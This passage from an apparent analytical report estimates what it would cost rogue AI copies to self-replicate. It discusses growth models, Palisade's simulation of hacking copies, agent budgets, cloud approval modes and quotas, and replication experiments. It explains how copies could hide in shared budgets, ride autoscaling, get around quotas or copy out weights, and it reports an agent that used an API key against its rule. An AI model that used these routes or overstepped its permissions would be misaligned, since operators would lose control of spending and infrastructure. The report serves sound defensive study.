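The expensive copy makes $100 a day in profit and the cheap one makes $12, but the expensive copy's population still dies out because each replacement costs so much. The doubling time is 0.69 / (1/*T* − 1/*L*), so one cheap copy would take about eight months to become a thousand at the average rate. These results are sensitive to the assumptions: the cheap copy's population would shrink if each copy earned $43 a day instead of $48, and the expensive copy's would grow if each copy survived for 30 days instead of 18.

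A population that grows on average can still die out early through bad luck. If new copies and shutdowns both come at random times, a population that starts with one copy has a *T* / *L* chance of dying out, which is two in three for the cheap model. A $300 budget could start two copies, which lowers the chance to 44%. Ten copies would cost $1,440 and lower it to under 2%. A larger starting budget therefore makes the cheap model's population much more likely to survive, but the expensive model's population would still die out.

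Pooling money helps a population grow, but Qu and colleagues note that a developer who shares a wallet with the copies can stop them from reproducing by withdrawing the funds. Separate wallets avoid this, but a copy may then lose its savings when its server closes. If that always happened, the average cheap copy would have to survive for more than 17 days, rather than 12, for the population to grow.

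The model also assumes that each copy's income stays the same as the population grows, which is unlikely when copies compete for the same work. If the work they can do pays $4,400 a day in total, it can support 100 cheap copies at $44 each. Any more would push average income below what the population needs to replace its losses. A much larger population would have to find other kinds of work or stop paying for its hardware.

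### Copies that spread without weights

API-dependent copies can spread much faster because each new one costs little. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, considers agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out long tasks on a computer. Everything that distinguishes one agent from another fits in about 50 kilobytes of text files. An agent can copy those files to a new server in about a second, then download and start OpenClaw there. Some hosting companies offer small servers for free, and the agent's owner may have already given it a payment card.

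In the growth model, such a copy might cost $13 a day to run, based on the earlier estimate for DeepSeek V3.2 and a small server. If it earned $15 a day and a new copy cost $2 to set up (both figures are invented), it could pay for another copy after one day. The population would then grow as long as the average copy survived more than a day. Growth at that speed would depend mainly on how many customers the copies could find and how many accounts they could open.

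The essay also argues that these agents could evolve. An agent changes whenever it edits its own files, and the versions that spread best become more common, whether or not anyone intended them to spread. Defenders would therefore be most likely to stop the agents if they acted early, before versions that are good at surviving become the most common.

But the copies would also be easier to shut down in large numbers. The growth model treats each shutdown as a separate event, but a model provider that learned to recognise the agents could cut off thousands of them in a day. Hosting companies could close their servers, and payment companies could block their accounts. The essay rates shutdown as anywhere from simple to very difficult. The hardest agent to shut down would be one that runs an open-weight model on a decentralised network where no single company controls the servers.

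*Personality Self-Replicators* compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses. The essay describes copies that might run cryptocurrency scams, send phishing messages or use up other people's computing power, but argues that they are unlikely to threaten humanity. It argues that self-hosted copies are more dangerous, because a model able to steal its own weights and run them elsewhere might also be capable enough to try to take control. That reasoning applies only to closed models, because copying an open-weight model requires no theft.

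The comparison with viruses also gives some reason for concern. In 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a widespread malware program, and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year. Qu and colleagues argue that even a few agents could have a large effect if they were hard to shut down and could pay their own running costs.

### The cost of 13,000 copies

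The largest population figure in this debate comes from a simulator built by Palisade Research, the security lab behind the replication experiments of Air and colleagues. The simulator uses the speed and success rate from those experiments and assumes that every new copy attacks more computers. With the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus, it projected 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. At that rate, the population doubles about every 53 minutes.

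If each copy ran on two rented H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, 13,000 copies would cost $65,000 to $104,000 an hour, or about $1.6 million to $2.5 million a day. Reaching that size would cost less than maintaining it, because most of the copies appear near the end. With steady exponential growth, the first twelve hours would total about 16,500 copy-hours and cost roughly $82,000 to $132,000. The smaller model that runs on a single A100 would cut the hourly cost of 13,000 copies to between $13,000 and $26,000.

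The simulated copies don't pay any of this, because they run on hijacked compute. Their growth depends on how many vulnerable computers they can find, and the simulator assumes an unlimited supply. At two H100s per copy, the population would occupy 26,000 GPUs, all in poorly protected machines that the copies could reach. If only 500 suitable machines existed, growth at the same rate would stop in less than eight hours.

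Palisade's researchers call the result an upper limit. The computers in their experiments had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. The copies that Opus installed were Qwen models, so the population could keep growing at the rate given for Opus only if the Qwen copies were as good at hacking as Opus, or if each copy could keep using Opus through a paid account that Anthropic failed to close.

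According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the world is close to the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, considers the test computers far too easy to break into. He expects the same agents to look much less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

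In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence also doubts that the strongest models could spread this way, because they need too much hardware. Other experts in the article warn that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would look suspicious. The hardware objection is weaker for a 27-billion-parameter model, which fits on a gaming card, although a smaller model may also be worse at breaking into computers.

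Watkins is more worried about criminals who use agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack. Such an agent has a sponsor, so it doesn't need to earn money. A group with $1 million could rent a server to run the trillion-parameter copy in the table for about four and a half years, switching to a new server whenever a hosting company shut one down.

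## Spending records: what coding and research agents are given

In 2026, people gave coding and research agents from a few dollars to more than $200,000 for a single project. At current GPU rental prices, the largest of these budgets would pay to run a copy of a trillion-parameter model for most of a year. But almost all of the money was spent on tokens, and a self-hosted copy needs GPUs. Agents that train models do get GPUs, but usually only a few, for hours or days.

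### Mathematics and software projects

An agent works on each FrontierMath Erdős problem until it solves the problem, spends $300, or reaches 72 hours of working time. It can pass parts of the job to subagents. Epoch AI tested five models on all 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two within the budget, and the other models solved none.

Astra's run must have used about $37,000 worth of tokens. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost at roughly $20,000, which is what 68 attempts cost at $300 each, but the pricing error mentioned earlier let most attempts go well past $300.

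Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups, which brought total spending to over $220,000. Astra solved three more problems, and each solution cost between $363 and $1,384. The most expensive one took 84 hours. The 14 successful attempts together cost less than $4,600, about 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest was spent on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Anyone who pays for research like this expects most of the money to produce nothing, so an agent that spends $1,000 without a result does not look suspicious.

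Some operators set the budget in tokens instead of dollars. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a related test in which an agent gets four attempts at each open problem and can search the web and write up to a million tokens per attempt. At the API prices given earlier, a million output tokens cost between $2 and $168, depending on the model.

Software projects can run for longer. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the research organisation METR, an agent has to rewrite an entire program without seeing the original code and reproduce its output exactly. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. One of the largest tasks took an agent 19 days with no human help and cost $2,600. That is about $5.70 an hour, roughly the cost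 of renting two H100s.

The largest software project with a published cost is the conversion of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 workflows that ran over 11 days. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or fixed some code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, Sumner was running 64 agents by himself, in four workflows of 16 agents each.

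The agents used 5.9 billion new input tokens and 690 million output tokens. They also reread 72 billion tokens that the provider had stored from earlier requests. Sumner puts the total cost at around $165,000 at API prices, an average of $625 an hour. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

The token counts are consistent with prices per million tokens of $10 for new input, $50 for output and $1 for cached input. If those were the prices, rereading cached input cost $72,000, about twice as much as the agents' output. The same tokens would have cost about half as much at the Claude Opus prices in the earlier table, with the usual discount for cached input.

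MirrorCode's public leaderboard lets each attempt use up to 10 billion tokens over seven days. With Bun's mix of tokens, that many would cost roughly $21,000 at the prices that fit Bun's total, or about $10,500 at Opus prices. That is several times what one of MirrorCode's largest published runs cost.

MirrorCode's agents, like those in the Erdős test, had no internet access. Sumner's agents worked on a server rented from Amazon and sent their code to a shared repository, so they had a connection to the outside. The server didn't have enough disk space to give each agent its own copy of the code, and it crashed several times during testing. Translating and testing code doesn't require a GPU, so an agent trying to host a copy of its own model would probably have needed hardware from elsewhere.

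### Research agents that hold GPUs

Post-training turns a newly trained model, which can do little more than continue a text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Fine-tuning is the main way to do this. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) makes post-training the agent's entire task. Each agent gets one H100 for 10 hours, internet access and an open-weight model with 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters. It must raise the model's score on one of seven tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and function calling (writing the commands that operate a software tool). The agent finds its own training data and chooses its own method. Four models and seven tests make 28 jobs.

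The GPU costs up to $30 per job, or $840 for all 28. Token costs ranged from less than $35 to about $910 per run. These token figures appear to cover all 28 jobs, because one job that Rank and colleagues traced with Claude Opus 4.5 used only $4.62 worth of tokens in 9 hours and 20 minutes. If so, the GPU allowance was worth more than the tokens in most runs.

In March 2026, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%, but that kind of post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours. The agents did better on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

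A rogue copy would also need to be good at function calling to operate tools. But the test covers only simple, individual commands, and an agent has to get long sequences of them right. The 89% may also be too high, because the same agent repeatedly trained models on the test questions in other function-calling runs, and the AI judge that checks for cheating can miss cases.

By November, scores had risen a great deal under the same limits. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for a new system that draws on a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training process at a time. The new system runs on GLM-5.2, part of the Chinese developer Z.ai's family of open-weight models. So an open-weight model with the right software can do this work much better than the best closed model could in March, with no more GPU time. This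 matters because self-hosted copies might try to fine-tune themselves and cannot rely on a closed model to do it.

Many agents in the original test left much of their ten hours of GPU time unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex took less than two hours on average. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the time ran out. With only one hour, agents reached average scores of about 10% to 12%. A much shorter limit would therefore make some agents less useful.

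An agent in this test has what it needs to run a self-hosted copy for a while. The 27-billion-parameter model that replicated in the experiments of Air and colleagues fits on one H100, and the agent can download the weights from the internet. But the copy would lose its GPU when the ten hours ended. The agent can't save unused hours or exchange them for time on another machine, so the copy would have to find new hardware before then to keep running.

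Some of the tests use an OpenAI model to grade answers, so Rank and colleagues also gave the agents an API key and told them to use it only for grading. In one job, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this rule after about two and a half hours, but after several more hours of failed training it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context. Only an instruction limited how the agent used the key, so it could spend more than its operator intended.

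Some agents get more than one GPU. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that had four A800s for ten hours to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The A800 is a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market. Four of them have 320 GB of memory in total, which is enough to run the 122-billion-parameter model at 16 bits but not a trillion-parameter model, even at 4 bits.

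The best-documented research budget at an AI company is for Anthropic's "automated alignment researchers", Claude agents that look for ways to make other models safer. In April 2026, Anthropic had them work on whether a weak model can be used to train a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the performance gap in seven days. The agents closed 97% in another five days and 800 hours of combined work, so an average of six or seven were working at a time. Tokens and model training together cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

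A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), followed in August. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel on one flaw in a model's behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposes a method and, once a monitor approves its code, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one H200. A separate evaluator scores the result, and the agent tries again. According to Anthropic, the agents found a fix for each of the ten flaws they worked on without making the models less capable.

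Even if all five agents trained models without a break, they would use 240 H200-hours on each flaw. At the late November price of $6.88 an hour, that is about $1,650 per flaw, or $16,500 for all ten. The real amount must be lower, because the agents also spend time reading, writing and waiting for approval. These figures exclude the cost of the evaluator and the agents' tokens. If an agent's work still cost $22 an hour in tokens and training, as it did in April, the full cost would be up to $5,300 per flaw.

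A single half-hour training run costs about $3.40, which supports the earlier estimate that an agent can fine-tune a small model for a few dollars. Most of the expense is in finding a method that works. A rogue copy that already had a suitable method, perhaps from a published paper, would only have to pay for the training. But Anthropic's agents would have trouble using their GPU time for anything else, because the monitor has to approve their code before it runs.

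Research agents also waste GPU time in ordinary work. *ComputeWise* (2026) compares the GPU time that Claude agents used for research jobs with what an efficient schedule would need. Software that planned the agents' jobs saved between 1.2 and 57 GPU-hours per run in 25 combinations of model and task. At the paper's assumed price of $6.88 per H100-hour, this was worth $8 to $394, while a typical run with the planning software used less than $15 worth of tokens. The savings are estimates based on simulated GPUs and recorded job times. The largest, 57 GPU-hours, is enough to run a copy of an agent on one GPU for more than two days. An operator who is used to that much waste may not notice if an agent uses the time for something else.

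### What these budgets would buy in copy-hours

The table converts each budget into running time for a copy at the rents used earlier, which were $1 to $2 an hour on one A100 and $20 to $32 an hour on eight H100s. For budgets of GPU time, it shows how long a one-GPU copy could run on the agent's own hardware.

| Budget | Agents and time | Resource | Amount | One-GPU copy | Eight-H100 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
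| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt | One main agent, up to 72 hours | API credit | $300 | 6–12 days | 9–15 hours |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all Astra attempts | About 200 attempts | API credit | $220,000 | 13–25 years | 9–15 months |
| MirrorCode, gotree | One run, 14 hours | API credit | $251 | 5–10 days | 8–13 hours |
| MirrorCode, one of the largest tasks | One run, 19 days | API credit | $2,600 | 54–108 days | 3–5 days |
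| Bun port | Up to 64 agents, 11 days | API credit and a rented server | $165,000 (tokens only) | 9–19 years | 7–11 months |
| Anthropic, April | Six or seven agents on average, 5 days | API credit and GPU time | $18,000 | 12–25 months | 23–38 days |
| Anthropic, August, one flaw | Five agents, up to 48 hours | GPU time, with approval of code | Up to 240 H200-hours | Up to 10 days | Not enough GPUs |
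| PostTrainBench, one job | One agent, up to 10 hours | GPU time and API credit | 10 H100-hours | 10 hours | Not enough GPUs |
| Post-training on four A800s | One agent, 10 hours | GPU time and API credit | 40 A800-hours | 40 hours | Not enough GPUs |

By value alone, every dollar budget in the table would run the small copy for at least five days. Only the two largest would run the trillion-parameter copy for more than six months. The GPU-time budgets are much smaller, and none includes enough GPUs to run the trillion-parameter copy.

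The agents' hourly costs differ much less than their total budgets. The 19-day MirrorCode run cost about $5.70 an hour, the gotree run $18, Astra's solutions about $15 and Anthropic's April agents $22. Bun's agents would have cost just under $10 an hour each if all 64 had worked the whole time, but 64 was the peak, so the real figure is higher. All of these agents cost several times as much per hour as the small copy, and the more expensive ones cost about as much as the trillion-parameter copy.

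### Why the table overstates what an agent could use

The main problem with the conversion is that most of these budgets were API credit, which a self-hosted copy can't use to rent a GPU. A better measure is how long the credit would run an API-dependent copy. The example agent from the price calculations, which takes 500 steps a day, costs $3,422 a month with Claude Opus. At that rate, credit equal to the cost of the Bun port would run it for four years, and $18,000 would run it for about five months. An agent using GPT-6 Astra continuously, at $15 an hour, would take 20 months to spend $220,000.

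So the largest budgets would also be enough to run an API-dependent copy for a long time, but only while the account's owner kept paying and the provider kept the account open. The copy would need a way to reach the provider from outside the original machine. Epoch AI's agents could not have arranged that from their sealed containers, but Bun's agents at least had an outside connection.

Some of the totals are also misleading because many agents shared them. Epoch AI's $220,000 paid for about 200 completed attempts, or roughly $1,100 each. Bun's $165,000 was about $2,600 for each of 64 agents, and Anthropic's $18,000 was about $2,700 per agent if six or seven were working. Each of these shares would pay to run the small copy for about three weeks to four months, but the trillion-parameter copy for less than six days.

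Agents that share an account could spend more than the average share if the account has only an overall limit, and the larger the total, the less their extra spending would stand out. While Bun's agents were using $625 worth of tokens an hour, a copy on one A100 would have added less than half a percent to that spending, and a copy on eight H100s would have added 3% to 5%. In Epoch AI's tests, by contrast, each attempt had its own limit and its own container, so an agent couldn't draw on money meant for another problem.

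Published budgets also come mostly from unusually large or ambitious projects. Epoch AI gives MirrorCode agents enough money for long tasks, and the Bun port was a demonstration of what a new model could do. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and its employees don't pay for their tokens (Willison, 2026), so the $165,000 is what an outside customer would have paid. An ordinary company might not have approved that expense, and Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs in the old version.

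The public record may also omit the largest budgets. Epoch AI noted in September that the most impressive mathematical results had come from inside AI companies, which had disclosed little about their methods. By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems on Epoch AI's benchmark page. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Agents inside an AI company may also have much easier access to GPUs than those in the table, and some may work close to the weights of closed models.

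At the other end of the range, Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks allow only about $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. If everyday coding tasks cost about the same, a developer who gives an agent five of them each working day would spend about $110 to $1,100 a month. A copy running on one A100 costs $730 to $1,460 a month, so it would at least double the bill in most cases, and anyone who looked at the bill would probably notice.

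A company with 200 such developers would spend $22,000 to $220,000 a month, and the same copy would add between 0.3% and 7% to the bill. At the low end, the extra cost could easily pass for normal monthly variation. An agent that can spend only one developer's allowance is therefore in a much weaker position than one that can spend from the whole company's account.

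## Platform limits: what agents that manage production infrastructure can use

Agents that manage production infrastructure, the servers and networks behind a running service, often need permission to change it more than they need money of their own. They deploy new versions of a service, add servers when traffic rises, replace failed machines and restore data from backups. Ordinary software already does some of this, such as an autoscaler that adds a server whenever the existing ones pass a set load. An agent can also work out why a service is slow and choose between several remedies. Two commercial examples are AWS DevOps Agent, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running).

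The "budget" of such an agent can mean three very different things. It can mean the cost of the agent's own tokens or working time, or the new servers the agent may rent on its operator's account. It can also mean the servers the operator already owns or rents, which the agent can control and which may be worth far more than the other two.

The running cost is usually small. AWS charges $0.0083 for each second its agent works, or about $30 an hour. Its example bills range from $39.84 a month for a team with ten investigations to $2,290.80 for an organisation with 500 incidents. Microsoft's *Pricing and Billing* lists a price of $0.10 per billing unit, so Azure SRE Agent costs about $292 a month before it does any work. Diagnosing and fixing a failed deployment with Claude Opus 4.6 adds about $8.65. As with API credit, the agent cannot use this money to rent a server for a rogue copy.

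### Which actions need approval

Azure SRE Agent can change infrastructure without asking for approval if its operator allows it. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the agent can run almost any command its permissions cover in Azure's command-line tool, including commands that create or resize servers. Microsoft blocks commands that delete resources or open Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and access keys. Blocking deletion protects customers' data, but a person then has to remove any server the agent created by mistake.

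In Review mode, an administrator must approve each change to Azure infrastructure. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for production incidents, and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it handle familiar problems alone. But new incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode. An operator who keeps these defaults could therefore have an agent that asks for approval in a chat but not when it responds to an incident.

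An agent's autonomy matters only where it has permission to act. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that a new agent has no access until the operator assigns it a resource group (a set of servers, databases and other resources managed together). At the "Reader" level, the agent must borrow an administrator's permissions for each change. At the "Privileged" level, it can change the types of resource that Azure finds in the group. If the group contains only web applications, the agent may not be able to create a GPU server. An operator can remove that restriction by granting the general Contributor role, which covers everything in the group.

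Microsoft runs more than 1,300 infrastructure agents on its own services and credits them with mitigating over 35,000 incidents. In late 2026, it added connections to AWS and Google Cloud as a preview, according to Microsoft's *azure sre agent*. Google Cloud connections start with read access, and each cloud's own permissions still apply. But an operator who grants write access everywhere could give a single agent control over servers at three cloud companies.

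AWS is stricter. At first, the only changes its agent could make were opening tickets and support cases. On 25 August 2026, AWS let it make other changes, but the agent has to pause until an operator approves or rejects each one.

When an operator approves one of these changes, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources involved, and only if the operation is on its list of supported actions. The role that AWS supplies for these changes is much broader. Its policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, permits every action in nearly every service, except those that manage identities, credentials and accounts, but the agent never gets all of these permissions at once.

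In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tested this with two deliberately broken networks. The agent restored a missing network route after Takayama approved the change. It could not restore a missing firewall rule because AWS had not put that action on the list, even though the broad role permitted it.

AWS also blocks some operations even when an operator has approved them. The agent cannot delete resources or loosen the boundaries on its own permissions. It also cannot launch a server with a role attached, which would let programs on that server use the AWS account. This makes it harder for copies to multiply, because a copy on a server without such a role could still run a model but would need credentials from somewhere else to start more servers in the account.

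The product is now called AWS Ops Agent, which MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) describes as the next version of DevOps Agent. In December, AWS added specialist agents for subjects such as networking and cloud costs, according to its *Document history*.

### Quotas on new servers

A server must fit within the account's quota, whether a person or an agent orders it. *Amazon EC2 service quotas* lists the default limits for EC2, AWS's server rental service. These limits apply to each region, a geographical group of data centres, and a request that would exceed them fails. New accounts often have GPU quotas that are low or zero. In *I need more vCPU for g2.2xlarg*, a post on AWS's support forum, a customer could not start a server with a single GPU because the account's limit for that type of server was zero.

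EC2 raises quotas automatically as an account's usage increases, according to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, and customers can ask for more. AWS says it reviews all such requests. A forum answer in *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests* says AWS approves small increases automatically and asks about the intended use of large ones. A quota is therefore a much stronger barrier for a new account than for one that has rented hundreds of GPUs for a year.

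An agent might also be able to request a higher quota itself, because AWS's broad role does not exclude Service Quotas, the service that handles these requests. AWS would still have to support the action, and an operator would have to approve it.

AWS counts its quotas in virtual processors (vCPUs) rather than GPUs, and customers can use one quota for different machines in the same family. In an example from AWS, two older GPU machines use 192 vCPUs, the same as one newer machine with eight B200s. The older pair has 640 GB of GPU memory (sixteen A100s with 40 GB each), while the B200 machine has about 1,440 GB. So an agent that can change the machine type could fit a much larger model under the same quota. Four B200 machines would hold the 5-terabyte closed model assumed earlier and would need a quota of 768 vCPUs.

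How much compute an agent can use also depends on how the cloud company divides its quotas. An AWS account whose quotas allow one eight-GPU machine in each of five regions can run five machines. Google Cloud sets GPU quotas by project and region but also limits the total across all regions, which can prevent this. Azure sets vCPU quotas by machine family for each region and subscription (its unit for billing and permissions). A company with many projects or subscriptions may have many separate quotas, and an agent with access to all of them can use their sum.

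Many companies also use Kubernetes, the system for managing containers, to divide a cluster of servers into sections called namespaces, often one for each team. A setting called a ResourceQuota caps the processors, memory and GPUs that the containers in a namespace may request. If a namespace has a quota of eight GPUs and its containers have already claimed eight, Kubernetes rejects a request for a ninth.

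Lowering a ResourceQuota does not affect existing containers, so it cannot remove a copy of the agent that is already running in one. An agent could get around a quota by editing it or by creating a new namespace without one, unless its permissions prevent both. AWS gives its agent read-only access to Kubernetes clusters, so the agent cannot make either change directly. Operators can also limit that access to particular namespaces.

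### Which spending tools stop an agent

The operator can set a monthly limit on Azure SRE Agent's own use of between 500 and 1,000,000 billing units, or $50 to $100,000 at $0.10 each. When the agent reaches the limit, Microsoft stops its chat and actions until the next month or until someone raises the limit.

The cap does not cover the servers the agent manages. A server the agent has already started keeps running, and Azure keeps charging the operator for it. With the minimum cap of $50, the agent could still carry out five or six full repairs. If one repair added a server with eight H100s at $20 an hour, that server alone would cost more than $50 after two and a half hours.

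The tools that track costs for AWS's DevOps Agent mostly send alerts. *Setting up real time budget alerts for AWS DevOps Agent usage* (Gandha and Mishra) describes an alarm that notifies a team when the agent's daily use passes a threshold. The team then decides what to do. AWS also points customers to its usage reports and to AWS Budgets, which compares spending with a planned amount.

General cloud budgets have two weaknesses as a defence against a rogue copy. Billing data usually arrives hours late, and by default a budget at AWS, Azure or Google Cloud only sends an alert. Customers can set the alert to trigger an automatic response, such as stopping certain servers or disabling billing, but a company may hesitate because this could shut down its own service.

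If an alert takes 12 hours to arrive, a copy running on one A100 will have cost $12 to $24 by then, and one running on eight H100s will have cost $240 to $384. The smaller copy might never trigger an alert, because it adds so little to a company's bill.

Newer products put stricter limits on models and agents. Amazon Bedrock Gateway lets administrators set model spending limits for each user or group, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). This could restrict an API-dependent copy that uses the company's model account. AWS Greenlight, still in preview, turns plain-language instructions into rules that software checks separately from the model. A rule against starting GPU servers would then apply even if the instruction dropped out of the agent's context.

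MarketBeat reports that Delta Air Lines built its own switch to block traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. The switch might stop an agent from causing more trouble, but Delta would still have to find any server the agent had already started.

### Two companies with different agents

The two invented companies below show how much the three kinds of budget can differ. A vCPU costs $0.05 an hour and a server with eight H100s costs $25 an hour. The agent's running cost is AWS's largest example bill. Each agent may add servers when demand rises.

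| | Web service | Model-serving company |
|---|---|---|
| Existing fleet | 50 servers with 400 vCPUs, no GPUs | 40 servers with 320 H100s |
| Cost of the fleet | $14,600 a month | $730,000 a month |
| New capacity the agent may add | 50 servers with 400 vCPUs | 20 servers with 160 H100s |
| Cost of that capacity | Up to $14,600 a month | Up to $365,000 a month |
| Agent's own running cost | $2,291 a month | $2,291 a month |

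At the model-serving company, the fleet costs more than 300 times as much as the agent. A report of only the agent's own costs would look almost the same at both companies.

#### A web service without GPUs

The web service's agent can add up to $14,600 worth of servers a month, which matches the lowest estimate for running a trillion-parameter copy on eight H100s, but these servers are the wrong kind for running a model that large. Suppose each has 8 vCPUs, 32 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 20 GB per second. Kimi K2 takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits, so holding it in memory would take at least 16 of them.

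Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, or 16 GB at 4 bits. Reading that much at 20 GB per second takes 0.8 seconds, so the copy could write at most 1.25 tokens per second. The example agent from the price calculations writes 500,000 tokens a day, which would take this copy more than four and a half days. Spreading the model across more servers wouldn't help much, because each token has to pass through the layers in order. The copy would also need time to process its instructions and earlier results, which requires a lot of arithmetic that GPUs do much faster.

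The agent might do better if it could choose a server with 128 vCPUs and a terabyte of memory, which would hold the whole model. If the server's memory bandwidth is 300 GB per second, the limit rises to about 19 tokens per second. At half that speed, writing 500,000 tokens would take about 15 hours. Reading would take another 7 hours if the server can perform 5 trillion useful operations per second and reuses nine tenths of what it has already read. Under these fairly generous assumptions, the copy could just about finish a day's work in a day. A GPU quota of zero therefore doesn't rule out a large self-hosted copy, so the operator would also need to restrict which types of server the agent can order.

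An API-dependent copy is much easier to fit, because its program might need only one vCPU and a few gigabytes of memory. If a quarter of the 400 vCPUs are idle, the fleet could hold about 100 copies without renting anything. Tokens would be the main expense. With DeepSeek V3.2, 100 copies would cost about $36,600 a month, two and a half times what the whole fleet costs.

Many web services already have an account with a model provider, for features such as a support chatbot, and the copies could try to use that account. Azure's block on Key Vault commands makes it harder for the agent to get the account's access key. But some companies keep keys in an application's ordinary settings, where an agent with enough permission may be able to read them.

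#### A company that serves models

The second company rents out access to a trillion-parameter open-weight model. Each server runs one copy of the model at 4-bit precision. When demand rises, the agent adds a server, which automatically loads the model and starts answering requests. One routine scaling step therefore provides the hardware and installs the weights for one large self-hosted copy.

The 20 servers that the agent may add could hold 20 such copies, 160 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model (one per GPU), or two copies of a closed model that needs 64 GPUs. A quota high enough to meet the company's peak demand has to leave room for these servers, even on days when customers don't need them.

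One extra server would cost $18,250 a month, which adds only 2.5% to the cost of the existing fleet. Customer demand could easily change by more than that from one day to the next. Checking how the server is used would reveal more than checking the bill, since a server that handles no customer requests should attract attention.

The agent may not need to add a server, because a copy could send its requests to the company's own model on the fleet that already serves customers. If each of the 40 servers generates 2,000 tokens per second, the fleet generates 6.9 billion tokens a day. The example agent's 500,000 tokens would be less than a hundredth of one percent of that. The copy would still depend on the company's service, but nobody would have to pay an outside provider for its tokens.

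Requiring approval helps less at the model-serving company than at the web service. The web service's operator would probably question a request for a GPU server or an unusually large machine. At the model-serving company, a request for another eight-GPU server is normal, and the operator may have approved several that week. Azure's Autonomous mode would not require approval at all.

More precise permissions could help by letting the agent choose how many servers run the service but not what program they run. Kubernetes supports this with a separate permission for changing the number of replicas in a deployment. An agent with only that permission could waste money on surplus replicas, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but each one would still run the company's approved software. This works less well for an agent that also deploys new versions of the service, because that agent has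 to be able to change the program.

A self-hosted copy would still need hardware elsewhere to escape the company's control, though it could download the open weights again from there. If the company served its own closed model instead, these servers would be among the few places where an agent could reach the weights. Copying 525 GB of weights out of the network at 1 GB per second would take about nine minutes, unless the company restricted outgoing traffic.

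## Experiments: how little hardware a working copy needs

A language model can make a working copy of itself on a machine with a single A100, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. In experiments Air and colleagues published in May 2026, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters did this in a third of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task. But the researchers supplied the second machine, so the agent did not have to find or pay for one, and they left it undefended. In later tests at Anthropic with much weaker hardware, small models could do many of the steps but not reliably all of them in a row.

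### Copies on one or two GPUs

Air and colleagues did most of their runs on a GPU server with two containers, one for the agent and one standing in for another computer. The agent received one written instruction and then worked without human help. After gaining access to the second container, it had to move the weights there, install the software that runs the model, and check that the new copy answered questions. The open-weight agents handed the copying to a second agent so that the earlier work didn't use up the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

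| Model running the agent | Model it copied | GPUs per copy | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Share of those runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 1 A100 | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 1 A100 | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 2 H100s | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
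| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

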